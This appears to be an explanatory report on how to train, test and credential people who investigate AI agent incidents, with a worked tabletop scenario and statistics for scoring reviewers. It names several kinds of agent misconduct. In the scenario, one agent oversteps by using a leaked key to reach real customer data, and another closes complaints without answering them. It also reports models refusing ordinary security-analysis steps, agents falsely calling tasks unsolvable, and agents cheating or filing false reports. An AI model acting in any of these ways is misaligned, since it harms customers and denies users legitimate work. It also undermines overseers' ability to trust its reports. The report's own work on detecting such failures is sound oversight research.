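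The T1GER study was a randomised trial with 144 students. One group did a security company's existing range exercise, and the other did a version with the same technical task but better feedback, hints and a leaderboard. The second group found it more motivating, and those who finished took 65 minutes on average, compared with 73 for the first group. There was no reliable difference in knowledge. The second group did worse on questions about alerts unlike the one they had practised on (44% compared with 54%). This gap may be chance, but people running a course for investigators should watch for it, because the investigators' next case will also differ from the practice case. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the trial measures the effect of the redesign, not of training compared with none.

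An exercise can make trainees more confident with little gain in knowledge. Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *EduSOC*, gave 50 students a 90-minute exercise in sorting security alerts. The software contained the correct answers, and AI models played five colleagues, such as a network specialist, who would share findings without revealing those answers. Average knowledge scores rose from 6.50 to 7.38 out of 10, but almost all of the gain came from postgraduate security students. Management undergraduates improved by only 0.09 points, yet their confidence rose the most. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors scored an average of 63% on knowledge before the exercise and 64% after, while their confidence rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. Everyone who answered the later survey called the exercise effective.

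Other tabletop programmes seem to teach facts. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses' average knowledge score rose from 11.4 to 16.7. Results may differ between programmes because of how much teaching came with the exercise or how closely the test matched it.

The case for practising teamwork is stronger. McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance*, combined controlled studies of 72 training programmes with 8,439 participants and found medium-sized improvements in teamwork and team performance. These programmes were not specifically about incidents or AI. Exercises can probably improve coordination, but an organisation that wants better investigators should test what each person can do.

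### Generating new scenarios automatically

A good scenario takes a long time to build and loses much of its value once a team has played it. None of the 14 papers that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed pointed to material that another teacher could use directly. At the conference covered by Route Fifty, Simon Vernon of SANS said that ranges can often feel "static".

Programs can generate exercise scenarios from rules. In *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, Skandylas and Asplund (2026) start with a short description of a network, such as one with a website that needs a login service. One program finds possible networks that fit the description. Another adds a story, using a technique from video games in which players must find a "key" before they can open a "lock". For example, an attacker might need a password from one machine to enter the next. Skandylas and Asplund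 released their tools and 100,000 sample scenarios, which can run as a simulation or on virtual machines.

Rodriguez and colleagues use language models to turn an instructor's plain-English description of a network into a file that defines it. The three models they tested produced a valid file 17% to 28% of the time on a single attempt. The researchers then added a loop in which the model reads the error messages, proposes several possible causes and tries a different fix for each. With up to six rounds, between 84% and 99% of files were valid, depending on the model and the size of the change. Newer models would probably need fewer rounds. But a valid file only shows that the network should load, and the study did not test whether anyone learned from using the networks.

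Both systems produce networks with security flaws for an attacker to exploit. An exercise about an agent incident also needs transcripts, system prompts and plausible human decisions. An instructor could generate the network automatically and run a real agent on it many times with the same planted fault. Choosing runs that failed in different ways would give each team a fresh set of records. A person should still check that the planted fault caused the harm in each chosen run.

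AI can also play some of the people in an exercise, as in EduSOC, though students there sometimes got vague or inconsistent replies. However, the panellists at the conference agreed that AI agents are still a long way from being able to instruct and correct participants on a range.

### A worked exercise: two incidents in one weekend

After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face held a debrief for security leaders, who raised about 90 questions. SANS turned the weaknesses that the attack exposed into nine questions for other companies. SANS sells courses on the same topics and calls the list a rough self-check, so a good score doesn't prove that a team is ready. But the questions are useful for designing an exercise, because a team can demonstrate its answers to most of them in a timed drill.

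In the following invented scenario, a parcel company has two unrelated incidents on the same weekend. Ten people take part: an on-call responder, three investigators, two engineers, an incident commander, a lawyer, a press officer and the head of customer service. Four instructors run a small range, play outsiders and record decisions. The exercise lasts three and a half hours and is followed by a one-hour review.

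The instructors first write down the correct answer, a description of what happens in the scenario. A software supplier is testing a route-planning agent on a copy of the parcel company's data, in which someone has left a working access key. When the agent can't find a map file, it uses the key to enter the company's real storage and starts searching. The key belongs to a service account (an account for programs instead of people) that can read customer addresses although it needs access only to maps. Meanwhile, a manager has changed the system prompt of the company's own customer-service agent, telling it to clear the backlog of complaints by Monday. That agent closes 640 complaints without answering them.

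The evidence pack contains:

- 24,000 cloud-log entries, of which 1,900 come from the supplier's agent
- 90 days of records for every service account
- a network log from a machine whose clock is an hour fast
- the customer-service agent's transcript, the history of its system prompt and the official list of its permissions, which is wrong
- a list of file fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters a file
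- the on-call rota, the supplier's contract and a slightly outdated network diagram

One copy of the customer-service transcript doesn't match its fingerprint because an employee shortened it to make it easier to read. The original is in a backup. The instructors release the supplier's transcript only when the team asks for it, and its first 20 minutes are missing.

The exercise begins with a live drill some weeks earlier. Staff know that a test alert will come during a certain month, but not when, and the instructors send it at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. If nobody responds within an hour, the main exercise starts with the customer addresses already stolen. Otherwise, events unfold as follows:

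| Clock | Timed event | Decision or task |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A minor alert reports that the route-planning account has logged in from a new address; eleven harmless alerts arrive with it | Decide which alerts matter and whom to wake |
| 0:10 | Somebody tries a decoy password that no employee or program has a reason to use | Reconsider the first alert |
| 0:20 | The account starts 40 searches at once | Decide whether to suspend it, which would disrupt Saturday's deliveries |
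| 0:40 | The agent copies 3,100 customer addresses, unless the team has cut off its access | Save the evidence and establish the harm |
| 0:50 | A commercial AI model refuses to analyse the logs | Switch to another model |
| 1:15 | Customer service discovers the closed complaints | Decide whether to pause the second agent and whether the two events are connected |
| 1:45 | The chief executive wants normal service back within the hour | Replace all 30 access keys on the range |
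| 2:15 | A journalist asks whether an AI has stolen customer data | Agree on a statement that the evidence supports |
| 2:30 | The supplier calls about a test that went wrong, if the team has not already contacted it | Request specific records |
| 3:00 | The supplier's incomplete transcript arrives, if the team has asked for it | Revise the findings |
| 3:30 | The exercise ends | Submit one timeline and a separate explanation of each incident |

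The decoy password is there because the defenders said in the debrief that they should have had such traps. SANS argues that a careful human attacker may avoid them, but a fast agent that tries everything will probably set one off.

The next table paraphrases the nine questions and gives a pass mark for each. The pass marks are starting points that the instructors should adjust after a trial run.

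| What SANS asks | What the team must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Would a slow attack at 2 a.m. on a Saturday lead to a page within an hour? | Respond to the live test alert within 60 minutes |
| How quickly could you turn a huge amount of evidence into one reliable timeline? | By 3:30, put at least 9 of 12 key events in the right order, with a source for each |
| What has a given service account done in 90 days, and what can it reach? | Answer correctly for the route-planning account within 20 minutes, including its access to addresses |
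| How long would it take to replace every credential? | Replace all 30 keys within an hour and show that the old ones no longer work |
| Could you switch if your AI provider refused to help? | Resume the analysis within 15 minutes on a model that the company has already approved |
| What limits your agents, and do the limits work? | Test the customer-service agent's permissions on the range and discover that the official list is wrong |
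| Could you prove that nobody has tampered with your evidence? | Notice the altered transcript and recover the original |
| Do you have a plan for a supplier's test that breaches your systems? | Reach the right contact, request records by account name and time, and state what the company owes its customers |
| Have you practised two serious incidents in the same week? | Give each incident its own leader by 1:30 |

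To pass overall, a team needs seven of the nine and must meet two further conditions. First, by 0:35, someone with the authority to suspend the route-planning account must decide whether to do so and record the reason. The team may leave the account running to gather evidence only if it blocks the account's access to addresses. Second, the findings must treat the two incidents as separate and describe the missing map file as a probable reason for the break-in, since the agent's reasoning at that moment has not survived.

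In the review, each participant first writes down what they believed at 0:20, 1:15 and 2:30. The instructors then reveal the correct answer and go through the decisions in order, asking what the team knew when it made each one. If the team suspended the account late, the instructors establish whether the responder lacked skill or authority, because more practice would fix only a lack of skill. A few weeks later, the team should play a shorter version with different faults, because performance on the first day doesn't show what people will remember.

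## How to measure an investigator's competence

A test of investigators should show whether they can find the cause of an incident they have never seen, and whether their conclusions can be trusted. Most exercises count flags, completed tasks or correct answers, but these counts reveal little about false accusations or misplaced confidence.

### What to score

People can do well on one part of an investigation and badly on another, so a test should report several scores separately. Each of them is easy to game if it is the only one that counts:

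| What to score | How to score it | How to do well on this measure without investigating well |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | Share of the known faults that the trainee reports | List everything that looks odd |
| Step located | Whether the trainee names the step in the answer key, or how many steps away they are | Name a long stretch of the transcript |
| Cause identified | Whether the trainee's proposed fix would have prevented the harm | Propose ten fixes |
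| False accusations | Share of faultless cases, or innocent people and components, that the trainee blames | Never blame anything |
| Time taken | Minutes to a correct finding, with unsolved cases counted as unsolved | Attempt only the easy cases |
| Quality of evidence | Share of claims that a second person can confirm from the records cited | Claim only what is obvious |
| Calibration | Whether findings that the trainee calls 80% likely are right about 80% of the time | Give the average success rate for every finding |

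To measure false accusations, an instructor needs cases without a fault. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of AI judges, pairs transcripts that contain a planted fault with the clean originals. An instructor can give half the trainees the faulty version of a case and the other half the clean one. If the fault is in step 12, and 70% of the first group and 60% of the second suspect that step, most of the trainees who suspect it are reacting to something other than the fault.

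The instructions also affect the scores. The same study tested AI judges on faults that had left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that checked every step separated the faulty transcripts from clean ones perfectly, with a separation score of 1.00. Another judge saw the same steps but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, and it scored 0.69. People may respond differently, but every trainee should get the same explanation of what counts as a fault.

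### Hits, false alarms and rare events

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to raise an alarm. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they flag. Ability is the difference between the two after converting each to a position on a normal curve:

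d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z gives the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of the curve. A reviewer who is only guessing has a d′ of 0, and a higher value is better.

The average player in the browser game about approving an agent's commands caught about 66% of threats. scalex.dev gives no overall false-alarm rate, so we assume 20%. Since z(0.66) is about 0.41 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, d′ is about 0.41 − (−0.84) = 1.25.

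Now suppose this reviewer works where one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer flags 66 of the 100 harmful ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 66 of the 20,046 alarms are correct, or about 0.3%. In the game, where 34% of commands were threats, 63% of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct.

The next table adds two comparisons. The first is the same reviewer, now flagging an action only when nearly sure. The second uses rates measured in *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some with planted errors.

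| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct alarms if 34% of items are bad | Correct alarms if 0.1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game player, with the assumed false-alarm rate | 66% | 20% | 1.25 | 63% | 0.3% |
| The same player, flagging only when nearly sure | 14% | 1% | 1.25 | 88% | 1.4% |
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 1.13 | 69% | 0.4% |

A test with many planted threats can therefore give a reasonable estimate of d′, but the share of alarms that are correct in such a test does not predict the share in work where threats are rare. The organisers should publish the hit rate and the false-alarm rate so that employers can work out this share for their own systems.

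The hit rate also may not carry over to sessions where faults are rare, because people search harder when they expect to find something. When Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in each session, only 13.6% of testers refused it. The people and the commands differed from those in the game, so the gap between 66% and 13.6% may not be due to rarity alone. A good test would include a long session with one or two faults and a shorter one with many.

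When harmful actions are rare, the usefulness of a reviewer's alarms depends largely on the false-alarm rate, which takes many clean cases to measure. A trainee who raises no false alarms in 20 clean cases could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean cases with no false alarms. Trainees can judge single commands quickly enough to get through that many, but whole incidents take too long.

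Training alone is unlikely to solve the problem of rare events. For half of the alarms to be correct while the reviewer still catches 66% of harmful actions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,500, which corresponds to a d′ of 3.6. An automated filter that first removes most of the harmless actions would help more. If 10% of the actions reaching the reviewer were harmful, 27% of alarms would be correct at the original hit and false-alarm rates.

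Investigators usually start from known harm, so their base rate is more favourable. The bookshop case had five possible explanations. If exactly one is right and an investigator accepts true and false explanations at the rates in the first row of the table, about 45% of the explanations they accept will be correct.

### Scoring confidence with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how well stated probabilities match what turns out to be true. For each finding, the scorer takes the trainee's probability, subtracts 1 if the finding was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and lower is better.

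Suppose a trainee reports four findings with confidence levels of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and only the third is wrong:

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 0.4²) / 4 = 0.70 / 4 = 0.175

A second trainee reports the same four findings and is certain of all of them. This trainee scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, the same score as answering 50% every time. Both trainees were right about the same three findings, but the first gave some indication of which findings to check.

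Four findings are too few for a fair score. If the third finding had been right, the first trainee's score would have been 0.075. An instructor can collect dozens of predictions by asking for probabilities several times during each case, as in the auditing game with sabotaged research projects. Rare events also distort the score. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who answers "0.1%" for every action without looking at any scores about 0.001. It is therefore more useful to compare a trainee's score with the score from always giving the base rate.

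Asking people for a probability reveals more about their confidence than letting them skip a question. Guttman and colleagues included a "skip" option in NIST's mock cases so that examiners would not have to guess. In the phone case, 31.2% of examiners skipped a question about the last use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, and 9.1% got it wrong. Only 2.6% skipped a question about how many Wi-Fi access points the phone had logged, but 62.3% got it wrong. Many examiners probably did not realise that their Wi-Fi answer was doubtful, but a skip option can't show whether they were certain or only slightly more confident than not. Confidence should also be scored separately from accuracy because it can rise when accuracy doesn't, as it did with the new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

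### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two investigators who review mostly harmless transcripts will agree often even if neither can recognise a fault. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two investigators read the same 100 transcripts and each mark 20 as faulty. Both mark 12 of the transcripts and neither marks 72, so they agree on 84. By chance, they would both mark 4% of transcripts (0.2 × 0.2) and both leave 64% unmarked (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50, which means their agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect.

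The correction for chance agreement is smaller when both answers are common. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, two AI reviewers agreed on 729 of 792 judgements (92.0%), with a kappa of 0.829.

Kappa also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two people read 60 agent transcripts and judged whether an overseer should have intervened, with a kappa of 0.967. In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, annotators looking for the decisive step in failed runs started with a kappa of 0.64. An employer should therefore check what investigators were judging before relying on a high kappa.

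Two investigators can also agree closely because they made the same mistake, such as believing an agent's false final report. Sunde and Dror warn in their study of digital forensic examiners that "consistency does not imply accuracy or validity", as Forensic Magazine reports. Kappa can show that a method is unreliable, but testing whether the method leads to correct findings requires cases with known answers.

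### Who decides the right answer

Unlike planted faults, real transcripts don't come with a known answer, so someone has to decide what it is. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 transcripts of agents using websites. Six experts on such agents judged whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it had kept repeating the same actions. They could open the websites when the screenshots weren't clear, and they discussed ambiguous transcripts until they settled on an answer. The researchers treat these answers as the ground truth.

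One expert reviewed each transcript, and a second annotator also reviewed one agent's transcripts from one set of tasks. The two agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. Lù and colleagues call this high consistency but don't report kappa. Kappa would be about 0.75 if each annotator judged 30% of the runs successful, but about 0.41 if each judged 10% successful.

The remaining 10.7% limits what a test based on such answers can measure. A trainee who matches the answer key 89% of the time may be as good as the experts who wrote it, and the test can't show whether someone who scores 95% is better. It is also easier to judge whether an agent succeeded than why it failed, so answer keys about causes will probably be less reliable.

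Automatic checks are not a safe substitute for experts. Only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful passed the official scoring rules for these tasks. One likely reason is that a rule's author can't anticipate every valid solution. For example, an agent told to find a certain phone for sale may find a suitable listing that the rule doesn't include.

Statistical estimates of the decisive step can be unreliable too. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) compared the step an AI judge picked with the step that had the largest estimated effect on the outcome. The two differed 97.1% of the time, but none of the 190 estimated effects was statistically reliable after a correction for the number of tests. The step with the largest estimate was therefore close to a random choice, and chance alone would have produced almost as much disagreement. The researchers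 dropped the planned measure. A trainee who disagrees with an answer key like this has not necessarily made a mistake.

Planted faults that the instructor has confirmed with replays are the safest choice for a pass-or-fail test. Real cases are still necessary, because a test without contested cases would be easier than the job. Several experts should each write down an answer to a real case before discussing it, and the instructor should keep those first answers. If four experts choose step 6 and two choose step 14, the instructor can accept either answer with suitable evidence, and can also give credit to a trainee who explains why the records don't show which step is right.

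The disagreements can also improve the key. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, every remaining disagreement involved an agent that asked the user a clarifying question and offered an option that made no sense. The categories did not cover this flaw, and the researchers now plan to add it.

### How to test whether training works

No published trial seems to have tested whether training makes people better at investigating agent incidents. Searches of research preprints posted since mid-2025 found none, but they would miss a trial that appeared only in a journal or an internal company report.

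A few experiments come close. *Insights Generator* (2026) randomly assigned 12 experts to receive one of two AI-written reports on an agent's failures, without telling them which system had written it. Each expert had up to 90 minutes to improve the agent, which was then run on 100 tasks reserved for the final test. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), machine-learning researchers looked for 36 errors planted in a paper written by an agent, using either AI auditing tools or only the code and ordinary search. Both experiments tested tools rather than training. The randomised range exercise with 144 students did test training, but compared two versions of a course on conventional security alerts.

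A sound trial could recruit 160 working engineers and incident responders. Before assigning anyone to a group, the organisers should measure each person's knowledge of AI and investigation experience, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. They should then divide people into bands by these results and randomly assign half of each band to the new course. This prevents most of the experienced responders from ending up in one group by chance.

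The other half of the participants should spend the same number of hours on an ordinary incident-response course. If they took no course, any advantage for the trained group might come from extra practice or motivation. Both groups need the same interface, the same access to AI tools and the same scoring rules. The organisers should also ask participants at the end whether they saw the other group's materials, since colleagues may share them.

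The test should consist of cases that nobody in either group has seen. Half should come from the agent used in the course and half from a newer agent built on a different model. Suppose the trained group scores 15 percentage points higher than the other group on cases from the familiar agent but only three points higher on cases from the newer one. Then the course has mostly taught how one model behaves, and its benefits may disappear when the next model is released. Some cases from each agent should contain no fault, and the graders should not know who took which course.

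Everyone should take a second test about six months later, on fresh cases of similar difficulty. The organisers can prepare two sets of cases and have half of each group start with one set and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning or forgetting. They should also try out the cases beforehand, because experts misjudge difficulty. One question in NIST's phone case was rated "basic", but only 24.7% of examiners answered it correctly.

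The organisers can't replace the second test with records from ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. Cases with planted faults could separate these explanations, because the organisers would know how many there were to find.

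The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two averages, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations (not the d′ of signal detection). For a medium-sized effect of 0.5, n is 15.68 / 0.25, or 63 people. If a fifth of them drop out before the second test, each group has to start with about 80, which gives the total of 160. Scores on NIST's phone case had a standard deviation of 2.8 questions out of 24, so an effect of 0.5 is about one and a half questions. An effect of 0.3 would require about 175 people per group before dropouts. With six people per group, as in *Insights Generator*, the effect would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations, which few courses could achieve.

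A trial of 160 people could be too small for two reasons. People who learn in the same class tend to get similar results, because they share a teacher. With classes of 16 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between classmates' scores, the trial would need 1.75 times as many people, or 280. Dropout could also be much higher than a fifth. Four out of five people who registered for NIST's phone case never submitted results, so the organisers should pay participants or get their employers to release them from other work.

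Such a trial takes a lot of time. If each test had eight one-hour cases, 160 people would spend up to 2,560 hours on the two tests, in addition to the course. A company that trains only 20 people a year could still randomly assign half of them to take the course six months later, then combine its results with those of other companies that use the same cases.

### What existing credentials show

Employers hiring investigators currently have to rely mostly on certificates from neighbouring fields. SANS links its forensics and incident-response courses to eleven certificates from GIAC, a certification body. SANS says the courses include practical work on real forensic evidence, so the certificates reflect skills and not just concepts. GIAC says its new AI-focused certificates are built around live labs and hands-on testing. A practical exam is probably a better guide to casework than a purely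 written one, because candidates have to find the evidence themselves. But these descriptions come from the organisations that sell the courses and certificates, and they include no comparison of how holders and non-holders perform at work.

Forensic Resources reports that certificates were linked to higher scores in NIST's mock cases. This is the best available evidence on certificates, but it is weak. In the phone case, 92% of the 77 people who finished had completed a certification programme, leaving only about six for comparison. Examiners with a certificate from a professional association or agency averaged 19.26 correct answers out of 24, compared with 19 for everyone. Examiners with more than ten years of experience averaged 19.77. These results give little reason to think that certificates matter more than experience, and answering multiple-choice questions about a mock case is different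 from doing the job.

The NICE framework is a US government catalogue of cybersecurity roles and the tasks, knowledge and skills that belong to them. It gives employers and teachers a shared vocabulary. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements to a competency area called AI Security. This area covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is much broader than investigating incidents. The next release, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), added one role, which concerns risks from suppliers rather than AI. NIST plans to include AI-related statements in existing and new roles.

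Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) advises teachers to link their courses to a framework such as NICE so that employers can understand what graduates have studied. This is sensible, but linking a course to a framework only shows that the syllabus covers the right subjects. A graduate of a course that matches all 90 statements may still be unable to find the step where an agent went wrong.

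The same report identifies the "AI forensics expert", who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm, as an emerging role. Its list of skills, drawn from 197 job advertisements over 12 months, includes digital forensics, Python and legal analysis. Advertisements show what employers think they need, which may not be what makes an investigator good. Employers also do not yet agree on what they need. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), the head of ISC2, an association of security professionals, says that banks and hospitals still describe these jobs very differently. ISC2's new coalition hopes to publish guidance on hiring by spring 2027 but will not set standards. ISC2 is also preparing a certificate in AI security.

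Courses on agent forensics have begun to appear. Tonex's *Agentic AI Forensics & Incident Response (A-AFIR) Fundamentals Training* covers agents' memory, tool calls, groups of agents, containment, threat modelling and governance. These subjects fit the work well, but the course lasts two days, so each gets only a few hours. Tonex's description mentions no exam and gives no results for past students. SANS's *Hands-on Agentic AI for digital forensics and incident response* (2026), a 90-minute workshop at a Melbourne conference in October 2026, had participants direct an AI agent through a simulated investigation and approve or reject each of its findings. An instructor could turn this format into a test by planting false findings among the true ones and recording which each participant approved.

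None of these certificates, frameworks or courses comes with evidence that it predicts how well someone investigates agent incidents at work. To get that evidence, employers could hide fake cases in ordinary work, as Sunde and Dror recommend, and compare the scores of people with and without a credential after allowing for experience. In the meantime, they can give applicants several unseen cases, including some without a fault, and ask for the cause, the supporting records and the probability that their answer is right. A handful of cases will show which applicants confidently blame a component that wasn't at fault, but it's too few to rank applicants precisely.

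## Investigating with AI help without losing the skill

At least two of the three groups that investigated the July 2026 incident had AI models read most of the evidence, because there was too much for a small team to read on its own. Investigators who work this way have to catch the models' mistakes, and they need enough practice without AI to stay good at catching them.

### Splitting, labelling and grouping the records

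The investigator first splits the records into pieces, such as whole transcripts, runs of ten messages or single tool calls. A model answers the same question about each piece, and the answers are then grouped. People check a sample of the answers and trace the interesting ones back to the original records.

Docent, a platform from the research organisation Transluce, lets an investigator set up these steps as a short program, which a coding agent usually writes. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes an example in which a database query selects 100 transcripts and the model answers a question about each one in a separate prompt, for instance whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and why. The model then gets all 100 answers in one last prompt and groups them by root cause. It gets only the answers at this point, so it can't recover details they left out. Investigators can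 choose to approve each model step before it runs, which helps them catch a badly worded question, but they still have to check the answers. Transluce's guide gives no accuracy figures.

The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a free tool that runs "scanners" on transcripts. Each scanner searches for one pattern, using either keywords or a model, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. The tool can also compare a scanner's labels with human labels and import transcripts from other systems, including Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

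*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) shows how such a scanner develops. Agents had done worse than expected on a set of hacking tasks. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and saw that agents had refused key steps, often calling them too dangerous. They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals because the models phrased them in many ways. They then had a model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

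In a check of 400 samples, 99.0% of the labels were correct. On the simpler question of whether the agent had refused at all, the scanner's F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the scanner flags, and a perfect score is 1.

These figures are a poor guide to accuracy on harder questions. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a researcher on the project supplied the correct answers. Dubois and colleagues say that scanners look more promising for explicit signs of cheating than for subtle ones. Finding causes is harder still. In the tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the best method found the decisive step in only 33% of failed runs. The 400-sample check also showed that the categories missed some agents that had given up after claiming a task was unsolvable, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect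 refusal.

Scanners also sometimes make mistakes that a human reader would be unlikely to make, such as reporting content that isn't in the transcript or carrying on with the agent's task instead of judging it. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the scanner cite the relevant lines and explain its answer before giving a label. They also warn that models can favour their own output or that of similar models. So investigators should, where possible, use a different model from the one under investigation.

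Protocol SIFT, an experimental project from SANS, gives the model a narrower role. SANS says it connects AI agents to more than 200 incident-response tools so that an investigator can direct them in plain language. The model chooses which tools to run and in what order, but only the tools produce the forensic output. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Rob Lee of SANS calls invented evidence the obvious objection to using language models in forensics. The design should make inventions easier to catch, because an investigator can check the output of each logged command. However, the model could still choose the wrong tool or overlook a relevant file. SANS says that it has not validated the system for forensic soundness and that courts can't admit the system's results.

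### What a clean random sample shows

Suppose a model has labelled 20,000 events as harmful or harmless. An investigator picks 100 at random, labels them without seeing the model's answers, and finds that the model got all 100 right. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

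The error rate could therefore be as high as about 3%, or nearly 600 wrong labels among the 20,000. When a sample has no errors, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so it falls to 1% for 300 labels with no errors and 0.1% for 3,000. A single error in a sample of 100 raises the bound from about 3% to about 4.7%.

The calculation is only valid if the investigator samples properly:

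- The sample has to come from all the labels, including "harmless" ones. An investigator who checks only the flagged events learns nothing about what the scanner missed.
- The events should come from many transcripts. A scanner that misunderstands one agent will probably mislabel many of its actions, so 100 events from three transcripts are worth far less than 100 from all of them.
- Uncommon labels need their own samples. If the model marked only 200 of the 20,000 events as "used a password", a random 100 will contain about one of them.
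- The person checking should not see the model's label first. Dubois and colleagues give the same advice, and also recommend several raters where the judgement is subjective.

### Why rare events need a targeted search

A low overall error rate is little comfort if the few errors include the events that caused the incident. Suppose five of the 20,000 events were decisive and the model labelled all five as harmless. If it got everything else right, its error rate is only 0.025%. The investigator is unlikely to notice the problem by sampling:

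| Events read at random | Chance of seeing at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 41% |
| 9,000 | 95% |

With only one decisive event, the investigator would have to read 19,000 of the 20,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A targeted search starts from what must have happened for the harm to occur. If somebody's data left the company, some account read it and some connection sent it out. The investigator can list every new administrator account, every use of a password and every connection to an unfamiliar address, preferably from logs that the agent couldn't edit. If the list has 400 events, including four of the five decisive ones, the investigator can read them all in a day and see those four. If they read 400 random events instead, they would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the decisive ones.

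Dubois and colleagues suggest a similar approach with scanners. To find agents that cheated by looking up answers online, an investigator can first flag all internet use and then read the flagged cases. Running both a keyword search and a model on the same records also helps, because the cases where their results differ are often worth reading.

People can only search for what they have thought of. The outside investigators of the July 2026 incident, for instance, searched for tampering only after stumbling on examples. So it makes sense to also read some unflagged transcripts in full. Good choices include runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly, runs that hit a limit, and runs in which an agent solved a hard task after failing easier ones.

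Investigators can test a search by planting examples in a copy of the records. If they add 30 falsified tool calls and the search finds them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. This bound applies only to falsified calls like the planted ones.

When a search produces a lead, the investigator opens the transcript at the cited lines, reads several messages before and after them, and looks for the same action in an outside log. If the scanner flags an agent for deleting a backup but the storage log has no record of a deletion, the investigator should list the claim as unconfirmed in the report, however convincing the scanner's explanation is.

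### Automation bias in people who check machines

Much of the best evidence on automation bias comes from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors' answers with known diagnoses. In one experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

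People also become less vigilant when a machine flags nothing. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. This is probably the greater danger for investigators, who may never open a transcript the scanner hasn't flagged.

Both experiments included far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see, and no patient's health depended on the answers. They are good evidence that people defer to machines, but they don't show how often this happens at work. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

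General lessons about AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The training did not remove the effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

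*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to people. The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen when the plant is behaving strangely. By then the operator has had little recent practice, because the machine has been doing the routine work.

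Bainbridge also noted that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. A very reliable system may therefore need the most investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

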